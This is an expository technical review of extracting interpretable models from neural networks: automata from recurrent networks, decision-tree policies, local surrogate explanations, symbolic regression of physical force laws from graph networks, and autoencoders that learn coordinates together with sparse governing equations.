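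An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every possible sequence and, if not, returns a counterexample. Nobody can test every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the check. They built a second automaton by dividing the network's internal values into a few large regions, then explored both automata in parallel until they found a conflict. Running the network on the disputed sequences shows which automaton is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* gets a counterexample and revises it. If the second is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. The method is eclectic because it uses both queries and internal values.

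The extraction method of Weiss and colleagues worked very well when the network had learned something simple. They trained 54 networks on languages defined by small random automata, and the method recovered the original language exactly in 36 cases. In one set of nine networks, eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, compared with 10 in the originals, and they agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random sequences, including some of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the older method of dividing the networks' internal values into cells often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

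The method also exposed faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, L\* found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction then failed. The last automaton L\* proposed had 134 states and was little better than guessing, probably because a small automaton could not represent what the network had learned.

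L\* needs a limited set of symbols because every state has an arrow for each symbol. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses automata that can handle very large or infinite sets of symbols, including the lists of decimal numbers that recurrent networks usually take as input.

### Trees that play games and control machines

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a strategy for choosing actions that earn rewards, by trial and error. Copying a policy into a decision tree is difficult because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations that never arose while the network was playing. An older method, DAgger, lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and retrains the tree on the enlarged dataset.

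*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which weights each decision by how much it matters. The weight is the network's estimate of the reward after the best action minus its estimate after the worst. Suppose the three possible moves in the video game Pong are worth 20, 20 and 19.9 points while the ball is far away, giving a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the moves might be worth 20, 5 and 5, giving a weight of 15. VIPER would then select the second situation for training 150 times as often. Bastani and colleagues also measured the size of the smallest tree that reached a given score in Pong, where 21 is perfect.

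| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The main purpose of extracting a tree was to prove properties of it. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played 50 games perfectly. An automatic prover then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and the prover confirmed that the corrected tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the original network, which didn't have this fault but might have had others, so the proof is useful only if the tree replaces the network.

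Harder tasks need much bigger trees. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took 3 nodes, but controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757. The robot's tree achieved a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

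### Explaining one input at a time

When no small model approximates the whole network well, a *local surrogate* can describe its behaviour near a single input. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly changed copies of the input, records the network's outputs and fits a linear formula to them, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SLIME, a 2025 method by Fong and Motani, uses symbolic regression to fit a formula that can be nonlinear, and adds real examples near the input.

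Tan and colleagues compared SLIME and LIME on five inputs from each of eight datasets. On the six classification datasets, SLIME came closer to the network's probabilities at 27 of the 30 inputs and LIME at one, with two tied after rounding. On the two regression datasets, SLIME had the higher R² at all ten inputs.

SLIME's higher scores were not always good. On California house prices, its R² was below 0 at three of the five inputs, which is worse than always predicting the average. LIME's scores there ranged from −6.6 to −74. A line fitted to the same neighbourhood used for scoring should do about as well as predicting the average, so LIME, which ran with its default settings, was probably fitted to a wider region. If so, the comparison exaggerates SLIME's advantage.

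SLIME's formulas can also be hard to read. One formula for a dataset of personal incomes combines nine of the 108 inputs in nested products inside a reciprocal, and it applies only to people similar to one particular person.

### The price of a closer copy

Towell and Shavlik noted that reproducing a network more accurately generally takes many more rules, and Craven and Shavlik noted that high fidelity may require very large trees in some domains. In Pong, VIPER's tree grew sixfold to gain the last point of the score. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace one decision through a deep tree but can't work through the whole tree.

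Images cause a separate problem, because a condition such as "pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" means little to a reader, and the pixels that matter change when an object moves slightly. The network that VIPER copied for Pong took images as input, but the tree received positions and speeds that a separate program had extracted from them. The tree therefore describes how to play once you know where the ball is, but not how the network finds the ball.

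Recent work has found uses for short, imperfect copies of networks. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolved sets of rules to imitate networks on three clinical datasets. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data, but more accurate on data outside the training range. *NeuroRule* suggests that the rules captured the data's underlying principles, though a small model also has less capacity to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules for use on small devices. For one dataset, its rules needed 30 of a chip's arithmetic units regardless of the network's size, while a lookup-table version of the network needed up to 301. On telescope data, its rules had a fidelity of 91.8%.

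*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves a gap between the rules and the network's behavior, and proposes networks that can be read directly as logical formulas. The claim about extraction is too strong, because a long enough list of rules can exactly copy any network with yes-or-no inputs. However, rules short enough to read do usually leave a gap.

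Even 99% fidelity on test cases does not show that a particular rule holds for every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking this is coNP-complete for a common type of network, both for M-of-N rules and simpler ones. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has none. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun described a way to check M-of-N rules against a network, but Wurm's result implies that no exact check is likely to be fast on every network.

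## Recovering known force laws from networks trained on motion

A decision tree or an automaton usually approximates a whole network. Physicists have had more success approximating one part of a network, after designing the network so that this part performs a single task. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues tested this approach on simulated particles whose force laws they had chosen, so they could check every formula against the true law.

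Each simulation contained four or eight particles moving in two or three dimensions under one kind of force, such as gravity, electric force or spring force. A network had to predict every particle's acceleration from the particles' positions, velocities, masses and charges at one instant, with no forces in its training data.

### A network that mirrors Newtonian mechanics

The researchers used a graph network, which computes accelerations in three steps:

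1. A *message function* takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers, the message from one particle to the other.
2. The network adds up all the messages arriving at a particle, component by component.
3. A *node function* takes this sum and the particle's own properties and returns its acceleration.

Both functions are small neural networks, and the same message function handles every pair. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out the parallel with Newtonian mechanics, in which a force acts between each pair of bodies, and the sum of the forces on a body divided by its mass is its acceleration. But the design doesn't require messages to be forces. In the basic version, each message has 100 components, and training can use them in any way that improves the predictions.

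A short argument shows when the messages will contain the forces in a simple form. Leave mass aside, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. Write φ for the node function, e₁ and e₂ for the messages from two neighbours, and f₁ and f₂ for the forces they exert. With only the first neighbour present, φ(e₁) = f₁, and with only the second, φ(e₂) = f₂. With both present, the node function receives only the sum of the messages and must return the sum of the forces:

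φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

A smooth function with this property is linear, so it only multiplies the message components by fixed numbers and adds the results. If a message has exactly as many components as the force, the function can usually be reversed, so each message component is a fixed weighted sum of the force components. For example, one component might be 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 0.8 times the vertical force, which is the force measured along a tilted axis.

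A force in a plane needs only two components, so when messages have 100, the node function can ignore 98 directions, and the messages can contain anything in those directions without affecting the predictions. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried three ways of making the messages compact. The *bottleneck* version has only two or three message components, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation. The *L1* version keeps all 100 but adds a small penalty for their total size to the training error, so components that don't help prediction shrink towards zero. The *KL* version makes each component noisy and penalises it for differing from pure noise.

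To test the argument, the researchers took the two or three message components that varied most (or, in the KL version, differed most from noise) and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. Each cell of the table gives the R² of these fits, first in two dimensions and then in three. A tick means symbolic regression later recovered the force law in both cases.

| Force | No limit | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
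|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.016 / 0.013 | 0.947 / 0.980 ✓ | 0.004 / 0.002 | 0.185 / 0.425 |
| 1/r | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 / 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 / 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r² | 0.004 / 0.002 | 0.993 / 0.994 ✓ | 0.990 / 0.977 ✓ | 0.770 / 0.214 |
| Spring | 0.032 / 0.036 | 1.000 / 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 / 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 / 0.214 ✓ |

Without a limit on the messages, no fit exceeded 0.036 and symbolic regression recovered no laws. Yet these networks predicted about as well as those with the bottleneck or the L1 penalty. On the two-dimensional spring, the average errors were 0.047 with no limit, 0.046 with the bottleneck and 0.045 with the L1 penalty. The unlimited messages presumably still contained the forces, spread across many components, but nobody could have told from the prediction errors that symbolic regression would fail. The KL version predicted far worse, with an error of 1.7 on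 the same spring, yet symbolic regression recovered the law from it.

The L1 penalty worked almost perfectly on six of the eight simulations but failed on the two with charges. The reason is unclear, since the L1 network's prediction errors on those two were close to the bottleneck network's. The KL results are also puzzling. The table lists the KL version as recovering the three-dimensional spring law despite an R² of 0.214, but Cranmer and colleagues also list a failed formula for the same case, found with a different search program.

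### Searching for one function at a time

For the symbolic regression, the researchers recorded 5,000 examples of the most important message component. The search could use the particles' masses and charges, their separations Δx and Δy, and their distance r. Supplying the separations and distance gave the search a hint, because the network itself received only positions.

For a spring in two dimensions, the search returned 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). It is zero when the particles are one unit apart and changes sign there, just as the force of a spring with a natural length of 1 does when measured along a tilted axis.

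For two-dimensional gravity, the formulas get closer to the force law as complexity increases. At complexity 8, the best formula was −184Δy/r², with an average error of 914. At complexity 12, it was −142m₂Δy/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the particle sending the message, and the error fell to 160. The r³ is consistent with an inverse-square law because Δy/r gives the direction of the force. At complexity 20, the formula also included Δx, and the error was 18. The selection score is higher when error drops more per unit of added complexity. It is 0.44 for the complexity-12 formula and 0.42 for the complexity-20 formula, so choosing by score alone would leave out part of the force.

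None of these gravity formulas includes m₁, the mass of the particle receiving the message, although Newton's law includes both masses. Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own experiments. They explain that the message function can compute forces, which the node function then divides by m₁, or it can compute accelerations directly, in which case m₁ cancels. Both options give identical predictions, so training does not favor the textbook force law.

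In a full distillation, researchers also fit a formula to the node function and then refit all the constants to the original data. Otherwise the constants would contain errors from both the network and the formula search.

In an example from Cranmer and colleagues, a trained network makes it possible to search for two nested functions separately. The data are a record of 100 moments, each with five measurements. The target is the square of the sum of exp(x₃) + cos(2x₁) over all the moments. A direct search has to test the inner function and the outer function (the squaring) together, because the data don't include the sum. A trained network with the same structure supplies the missing values, so the search can compare candidates for each function with the outputs of the corresponding part of the network. With a billion candidates for each function, this reduces the search from 10¹⁸ pairs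 to 2 × 10⁹ single functions. At a billion tests per second, it takes two seconds instead of about 32 years.

The saving depends on knowing in advance that the answer has this structure. When Cranmer and colleagues instead gave the search program the raw data for six particles under gravity, it returned a poorly fitting formula for the acceleration of particle 2 that used the positions of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not that of particle 2 itself.

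The same approach works with energies, which add up as forces do. In a variant of the network, one function returns the energy of each pair of particles and another returns the energy of each single particle. The motion follows from how the total energy changes with position and momentum. An energy is a single number, so the messages need no penalty. For charged particles, where the L1 penalty had failed, symbolic regression found the correct form of the pair energy, 0.0019q₁q₂/r, plus terms that don't depend on position and so don't affect the motion.

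### Gravity from solar-system data

Simulated particles have known masses, but astronomers have to infer the masses of planets from their motion. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on the motion of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, planets and larger moons. They used positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals, with 30 years of data for training and three more for testing.

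This network had more physics built in. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, it computed the force on one body and applied the opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the total force on each body by a trainable number to get the body's acceleration, so by Newton's second law that number plays the role of the body's mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1 and let training find the other 30. Because most of the solar system lies close to one plane, they rotated the whole system at random during training. They also used logarithms of distance to handle the wide range of scales.

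PySR then tested more than a hundred million formulas that used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division against 500 of the forces computed by the network. The highest-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation.

The masses were less accurate, with an average error of 9.1%. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6%. With these new masses, the formula predicted the orbits over the three test years as accurately as Newton's law did with the correct masses, while the network's predicted orbits drifted noticeably within months.

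The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons, and Nereid, a small moon of Neptune. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass shows up only in how it moves its neighbours. This is a limit of the data that a better network would not remove.

Lemos and colleagues used calculated positions from NASA's HORIZONS system, although they present the result as a discovery from real observations. NASA fits a detailed model of the solar system, including gravity, to astronomers' measurements and then computes where each body was. The data were therefore much cleaner than telescope measurements, and NASA had already used the law of gravity to produce them. The experiment still shows that the method can handle unknown masses and forces of very different sizes.

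### When the number of dimensions is unknown

A bottleneck of the right size was the most reliable option in the 2020 experiments, but choosing the size requires knowing how many components the force has. Tan and colleagues tested an alternative in SymTorch. Their network starts with 100 message components and, during the first 65% of training, gradually switches off those that vary least across a sample of about 10,000 data points.

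They repeated four of the two-dimensional simulations and searched for formulas for two message components in each. With pruning, all eight formulas had the correct form, as they did with the bottleneck. The L1 penalty gave six correct formulas and the KL penalty gave four. This count is generous because it includes formulas with a small extra constant and some with only one of Δx and Δy.

Tan and colleagues say that pruning removes the need to know the dimension, but they also describe it as continuing until the number of components matches the system's dimension. They don't make clear what determines when pruning stops. The L1 penalty doesn't require knowing the dimension. In the dark matter problem from the 2020 paper, it left only one of 100 components active.

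The results also changed when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments. Networks with no limit on their messages gave four correct formulas out of eight, compared with none in 2020. The KL version recovered the 1/r² law but not the 1/r law, the reverse of the 2020 result. Their networks were slightly deeper, which may explain some of the difference. A single success or failure in the 2020 table is therefore weak evidence about a method.

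SymTorch can also extract a different kind of formula from *physics-informed networks*, which are trained on data with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. Tan and colleagues trained three such networks on only ten data points each, then generated 5,000 points from each for symbolic regression.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading along a rod | sin(πx) · exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · exp(−1.981t) |
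| Vibrating string | sin(πx) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped spring | close to exp(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | exp(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The formulas for heat and the string are almost exact. The formula for the spring has a slightly wrong frequency and lacks the small shift of 0.10. For heat, the network also had to learn the rate of spread during training. The true value was 0.200, the network's estimate was 0.196, and the distilled formula implied 0.201.

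In all three cases, the researchers supplied the law and the method found its solution. Students learn to solve these equations by hand, so the experiments check the method. The method would be more useful for equations that nobody can solve, but many of those may have no solution that fits in a short formula.

### A good predictor with no law to extract

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits in 2025 had none of this physics built in. It learned to predict the next position from a long sequence of earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and even 100 steps ahead its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the previous position.

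The researchers devised an *inductive bias probe* to test whether the network had learned more than how to continue a curve. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then given a few examples of a new quantity, its predictions of that quantity should depend on the Newtonian *state*, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

The researchers created 100 small datasets, each labelling 100 points on orbits with a different simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and collected the copies' predictions for orbits outside it. For any two inputs a and b, they then calculated

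I(a, b) = −(average over the 100 copies of [prediction for a − prediction for b]²)

This number is close to zero if the copies consistently treat a and b alike, and strongly negative if they don't. The researchers compared it with that of an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state directly. The network should treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle does, but it often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

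The probe showed more clearly what networks learn instead in tests on the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move, but it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A network can predict legal moves without tracking the whole board, much as it can predict orbits without learning the force law.

In a more direct experiment, the orbit network was trained further to predict gravitational force. PySR found a different formula for each of five random samples of the network's predictions.

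| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five equations don't include distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search did not cause the errors.

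Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that the same trained network produced all five samples by computing one function that no short formula fits, so the search found a different poor approximation for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network had no simple force law, but they don't show that it had five different laws.

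The test was also harder for the network than for the oracle, which received the masses. The network had to infer them, with only two known forces from each test orbit to help. This is difficult because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem with Venus. But this can't fully explain the failure, because the distilled formula was still wrong, m₁/exp(r), when the researchers trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other.

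In a small test, three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the test is weak evidence of what current models would do.

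### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues, who blamed part of this failure on the 7,000 bins for each coordinate, used smaller experiments on simple waves to measure how well a network learns which bins are neighbours. With V bins and D training examples, the share of position that a linear readout failed to recover was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser.

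Continuous coordinates avoid this trade-off, but without noise in the training sequences, small errors often grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size the researchers tried.

Networks that could use 100 past positions still represented forces poorly. A linear readout of their internal values predicted the force with an R² of about 0.9, compared with 0.998 for the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. When the networks could use only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

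Over long stretches, the network given 100 positions predicted better than the one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's forces.

These experiments are less complete than the ones with graph networks. Every planet orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. A linear readout shows that a network's internal values contain the force, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Liu and colleagues also did not extract a formula. They used only the readout, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

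### What has to be built in

Symbolic regression can only find a law if some part of the network computes it. Tan and colleagues warn that an unconstrained network may spread one relationship over many components. A formula fitted to any one component would then describe only a fragment of the relationship. The graph networks avoided this because the message function was the only place where the network could combine information about two particles, and the messages were too compact to carry anything else.

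That design assumes that influences act between pairs and add up. If the combined effect of two neighbours differs from the sum of their separate effects, the argument that messages must be linear combinations of forces no longer holds. Lemos and colleagues also assumed two of Newton's laws of motion, leaving only the law of gravity to find. They acknowledge that their result depended on these assumptions and argue that no method can discover a theory without making some.

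Restricting a transformer to two past positions assumes much less, and might suit many systems whose future depends only on their present state. It produced a readable trace of the force, but not yet a law.

For a system whose law nobody knows, researchers would have to try several designs and choose between them. Prediction error is a poor guide, because it was nearly the same for graph networks with a bottleneck as for those with no limit on their messages, and it favoured the transformer that fitted ellipses. A better check is to repeat the symbolic regression on different samples of the network's outputs. This produced the same law all five times from the oracle's predictions, but never the same formula twice from the transformer's. A formula that recurs may still describe an error the network makes consistently, so it also has to predict motion in conditions absent from the network's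 training data.

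## Learning coordinates and equations together

In the force-law experiments, researchers gave each network the positions of the bodies. A video of a swinging pendulum provides only pixel brightness values, 49,152 per frame for a colour video of 128 by 128 pixels. The pendulum obeys a short law, θ″ = −sin θ in suitable units, where θ is its angle and θ″ is the angle's acceleration. The brightness of a single pixel follows no law this simple, because the pixel stays dark until the arm passes, brightens, and goes dark again. To get the law from the video, a method has to find the angle as well as the equation.

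### Picking terms from a library

When the right variables are already available, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) can find their equations. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, start with each variable's value and rate of change at many moments. They measure these rates, or derivatives, directly or calculate them from differences between successive values. The user writes a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and sin x. SINDy then looks for a weighted sum of a few terms that matches each variable's rate of change.

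An ordinary fit gives nearly every term some weight. SINDy sets every weight below a threshold to zero, refits the remaining terms and repeats. Suppose the true law is x′ = −2x, where x′ is the rate of change of x, and the library contains 1, x, x² and x³. The first fit might be 0.03 − 1.93x + 0.02x² − 0.04x³. A threshold of 0.1 would remove everything except the x term, and the second fit would give −2.00x. Thresholding can also remove a real term if its weight is small, and the size of a weight depends on the units. The weight of x² is a thousand times smaller if x is in metres than if it is in kilometres.

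Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz system, the three-variable model of convection:

x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = x(28 − z) − y
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

These equations have seven terms when multiplied out. SINDy picked the correct seven from a library of every product of the variables up to the fifth power, and its weights were within 0.03% of the true ones.

This is easy with three variables. Morina and colleagues give the number of polynomial terms of degree up to d in n variables as (n + d)! ÷ (n! d!). The table shows this number for cubic polynomials and the number of weights to fit, which is larger because every variable needs its own equation. The last row is for an image of 51 by 51 pixels.

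| Variables | Terms in the library | Weights to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 286 | 2,860 |
| 100 | 176,851 | 17.7 million |
| 2,601 | 2.9 billion | 7.6 trillion |

Brunton and colleagues call this growth factorial. With the highest power fixed at three, the growth is closer to n³/6, which is still far too fast for images.

They avoided the problem in a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The simulation had 292,500 values at each moment, which they compressed to three coordinates before applying SINDy. SINDy then found equations similar to a model that had taken fluid dynamicists about 30 years to work out. One of the three coordinates came from the research that produced that model, which made the equations much easier to find. When the data left out the period before the flow settled into a steady rhythm, SINDy found the wrong equations, with cubic terms instead of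 quadratic ones.

### Training a network to find the coordinates

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The first half, the encoder φ, turns the measurements x into latent coordinates z = φ(x). The second half, the decoder ψ, turns z back into x. Good reconstruction alone doesn't make z follow a simple law. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, therefore trained the autoencoder and a SINDy model together, minimising

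‖x − ψ(z)‖² + λ₁‖x′ − Jψ·Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖Jφ·x′ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁

Here Θ(z) is the library, Ξ holds the weights of its terms, and Θ(z)Ξ is the predicted rate of change of z. Jφ and Jψ describe how much the outputs of the encoder and decoder change when their inputs change slightly. The λs set the relative importance of the four parts:

1. The reconstruction error keeps information about the measurements in z.
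2. The error in the original space compares the measured rates of change with those that the equations predict after decoding.
3. The error in the latent space makes the same comparison in the coordinates z.
4. The sum of the sizes of the weights pushes unneeded terms towards zero.

The network can reduce the third part of the loss without finding better equations, by shrinking z and having the decoder scale it back up. This doesn't reduce the second part, which is measured in the units of the data. In the Lorenz experiment, Champion and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, which removed the third part.

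Every 500 passes through the data, the training program permanently deleted all terms with weights below 0.1. At the end, it trained for another 1,000 passes without the fourth part, which would otherwise have left the surviving weights slightly too small.

Champion and colleagues tested three simulated systems, training ten times on each from different random starting weights. They chose the number of latent coordinates by hand.

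| System | Measurements | Latent coordinates | Equations found in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 128 | 3 | 7 terms in two runs, 10 in two, 11 in one, 15 or more in five |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | 10,000 | 2 | 2 terms in nine runs, 3 in one |
| Pendulum video | 2,601 | 1 | correct law in five runs, a linear oscillation in one, 2 terms in four |

In the Lorenz experiment, each of the 128 measurements was a weighted sum of the three variables and their cubes. All ten models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, and the two with the lowest error had ten terms, three more than the true law. Champion and colleagues preferred a seven-term model because it was shorter. Finding the coordinates was easier than the number of measurements suggests, because weighted sums of them give back each Lorenz variable exactly. It was harder for the pendulum, because no weighted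 sum of pixels equals the angle. In that experiment, the five correct models also had the lowest errors.

For the spiral wave, three of the two-term models described a linear oscillation and six described a nonlinear one, with similar errors. All the data came from one starting pattern, so they may not have been varied enough to distinguish the two.

### Different equations for the same system

The seven-term model did not look like the Lorenz system:

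z₁′ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂
z₂′ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃
z₃′ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

Champion and colleagues then substituted z₁ = w₁, z₂ = −0.917w₂ and z₃ = 0.524w₃ − 2.665, which gives

w₁′ = −10.0w₁ + 10.0w₂
w₂′ = 27.7w₁ − 0.9w₂ − 5.5w₁w₃
w₃′ = −2.7w₃ + 5.5w₁w₂

Measuring all three variables in units 5.5 times smaller turns both 5.5s into 1 and gives very nearly the Lorenz system. But the researchers could find this substitution because they knew they were looking for the Lorenz system.

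Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates gives another valid description of a system, and a preference for short equations doesn't always pick out the familiar one. In the standard model of a population with limited space, w′ = w − w², where w is the population as a share of the maximum. In terms of z = 1/w, the same law is z′ = 1 − z, which also has two terms. An ecologist would prefer the first equation because w is proportional to the number of animals, but an autoencoder doesn't have that information. Researchers can still compare properties that don't depend on the coordinates, such as the number of resting states or the period of a cycle.

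A very flexible encoder could even make the equations uninformative. Near any state in which a system is changing, some choice of coordinates turns its law into z₁′ = 1, with all the other coordinates constant. The equations are then trivial because the encoder contains all the complexity. This works only over a limited region, because a system that keeps returning close to its earlier states can't have a coordinate that grows forever. But the encoder is always part of the description, and Champion and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is no easier to interpret than other networks. The full model also performed poorly outside the range of its training data, where its error in reconstructing the measurements rose from 0.00003 to 0.016.

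Unfamiliar equations can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues turned a single Lorenz trajectory into ten measurements, each a weighted sum of the three variables. They trained a linear encoder together with a small network that predicted how the latent coordinates change, then used PySR to replace the small network with formulas. One of the three was

x₁′ = x₀(−0.34x₁ − 4.46) − (x₁ + 0.53)(0.01x₂² − 16.31) + 8.72x₂

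After a linear change of coordinates, simulations with these formulas traced the two-lobed shape typical of the Lorenz system. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences from the Lorenz equations partly to the arbitrary coordinates and partly to the network's errors. Errors must play a part, because the formula above, when multiplied out, contains the cubic term x₁x₂². The Lorenz equations have no terms above second degree, and a linear change of coordinates can't raise the degree. Another of the three formulas has the same problem.

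The formulas nevertheless predicted new trajectories better than the network did. On a later stretch of the training trajectory, the network was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 8.2 compared with 15.7 for the formulas, though both errors were tiny relative to the data's variance of about 8,600. Retraining the encoder around the formulas reduced their error to 12.7. But over 200 new trajectories from random starting points, the formulas had a much lower average error than the network, with or without the retraining. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned rules that worked only on its one trajectory. The formulas also had an advantage because the true law is a polynomial and PySR, which was limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, could produce only polynomials.

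### Counting the variables

Champion and colleagues knew how many coordinates their systems needed. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate that number from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, since one frame shows position but not speed. They couldn't find the number by shrinking the network's narrowest layer until predictions failed, because training broke down well before the layer was as small as the true number of variables.

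Instead, they kept the layer large and measured the shape formed by its codes, the lists of numbers it produced for different moments. If the codes lie along a curve, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a surface, it quadruples the number. Suppose there are 20 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 160 within a distance of 2. The number has grown by a factor of 8, or 2³, so the codes fill three dimensions. The Levina–Bickel estimator applies this idea to the k nearest neighbours of each code. With T_j as the distance to the j-th nearest,

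dimension ≈ (k − 2) ÷ [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

Averaging over all codes gave the right dimension for every system where it was known, including 4 for a rigid double pendulum and 6 for an elastic one. But Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so any estimate between 3 and 5 would have counted as 4. It is also unclear why this rounding rule should hold for a flame. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) later rounded to the nearest whole number instead.

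A second autoencoder then compressed the codes to the estimated number of variables. To see what these variables contained, Chen and colleagues trained another network to predict familiar quantities from them. For a single pendulum, its average error in the angle was about 6°, compared with 20° when it used the two main directions of variation in the original codes. The variables contained much of the right information, but the method did not name them or produce equations.

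Chen and colleagues stress that state variables are not unique, and suggest that kinetic and potential energy could replace a pendulum's angle and velocity. But the two energies don't fully determine the pendulum's state, because they are the same whether it is to the left or the right and whichever way it is moving.

### Noise, few sensors and real machines

Noise is a particular problem for methods that need derivatives. If measurements taken every 0.02 seconds can each be off by 0.01, the difference between two neighbouring values can be off by 0.02, and the estimated rate of change by 1 unit per second. Champion and colleagues acknowledged that their method needed almost noise-free data. Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, treats the error in every measurement as another unknown. A network learns these errors along with a rule for how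 the cleaned data change from one moment to the next. The cleaned data then go to a SINDy autoencoder. The method recovered readable equations and estimated the noise accurately, but Ding tested it only on the Lorenz system.

Training can also avoid derivatives altogether. Gao, Williams and Kutz (2026), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, train a network to reconstruct a whole field, such as a map of temperatures, from the recent history of as few as three sensors. Training uses SINDy's equations to advance the network's latent coordinates in small steps, then compares the coordinates themselves instead of their rates of change. Gao and colleagues applied the method to real sea-surface temperatures, for which it found a linear model, and to videos of a pendulum and of flow past a cylinder.

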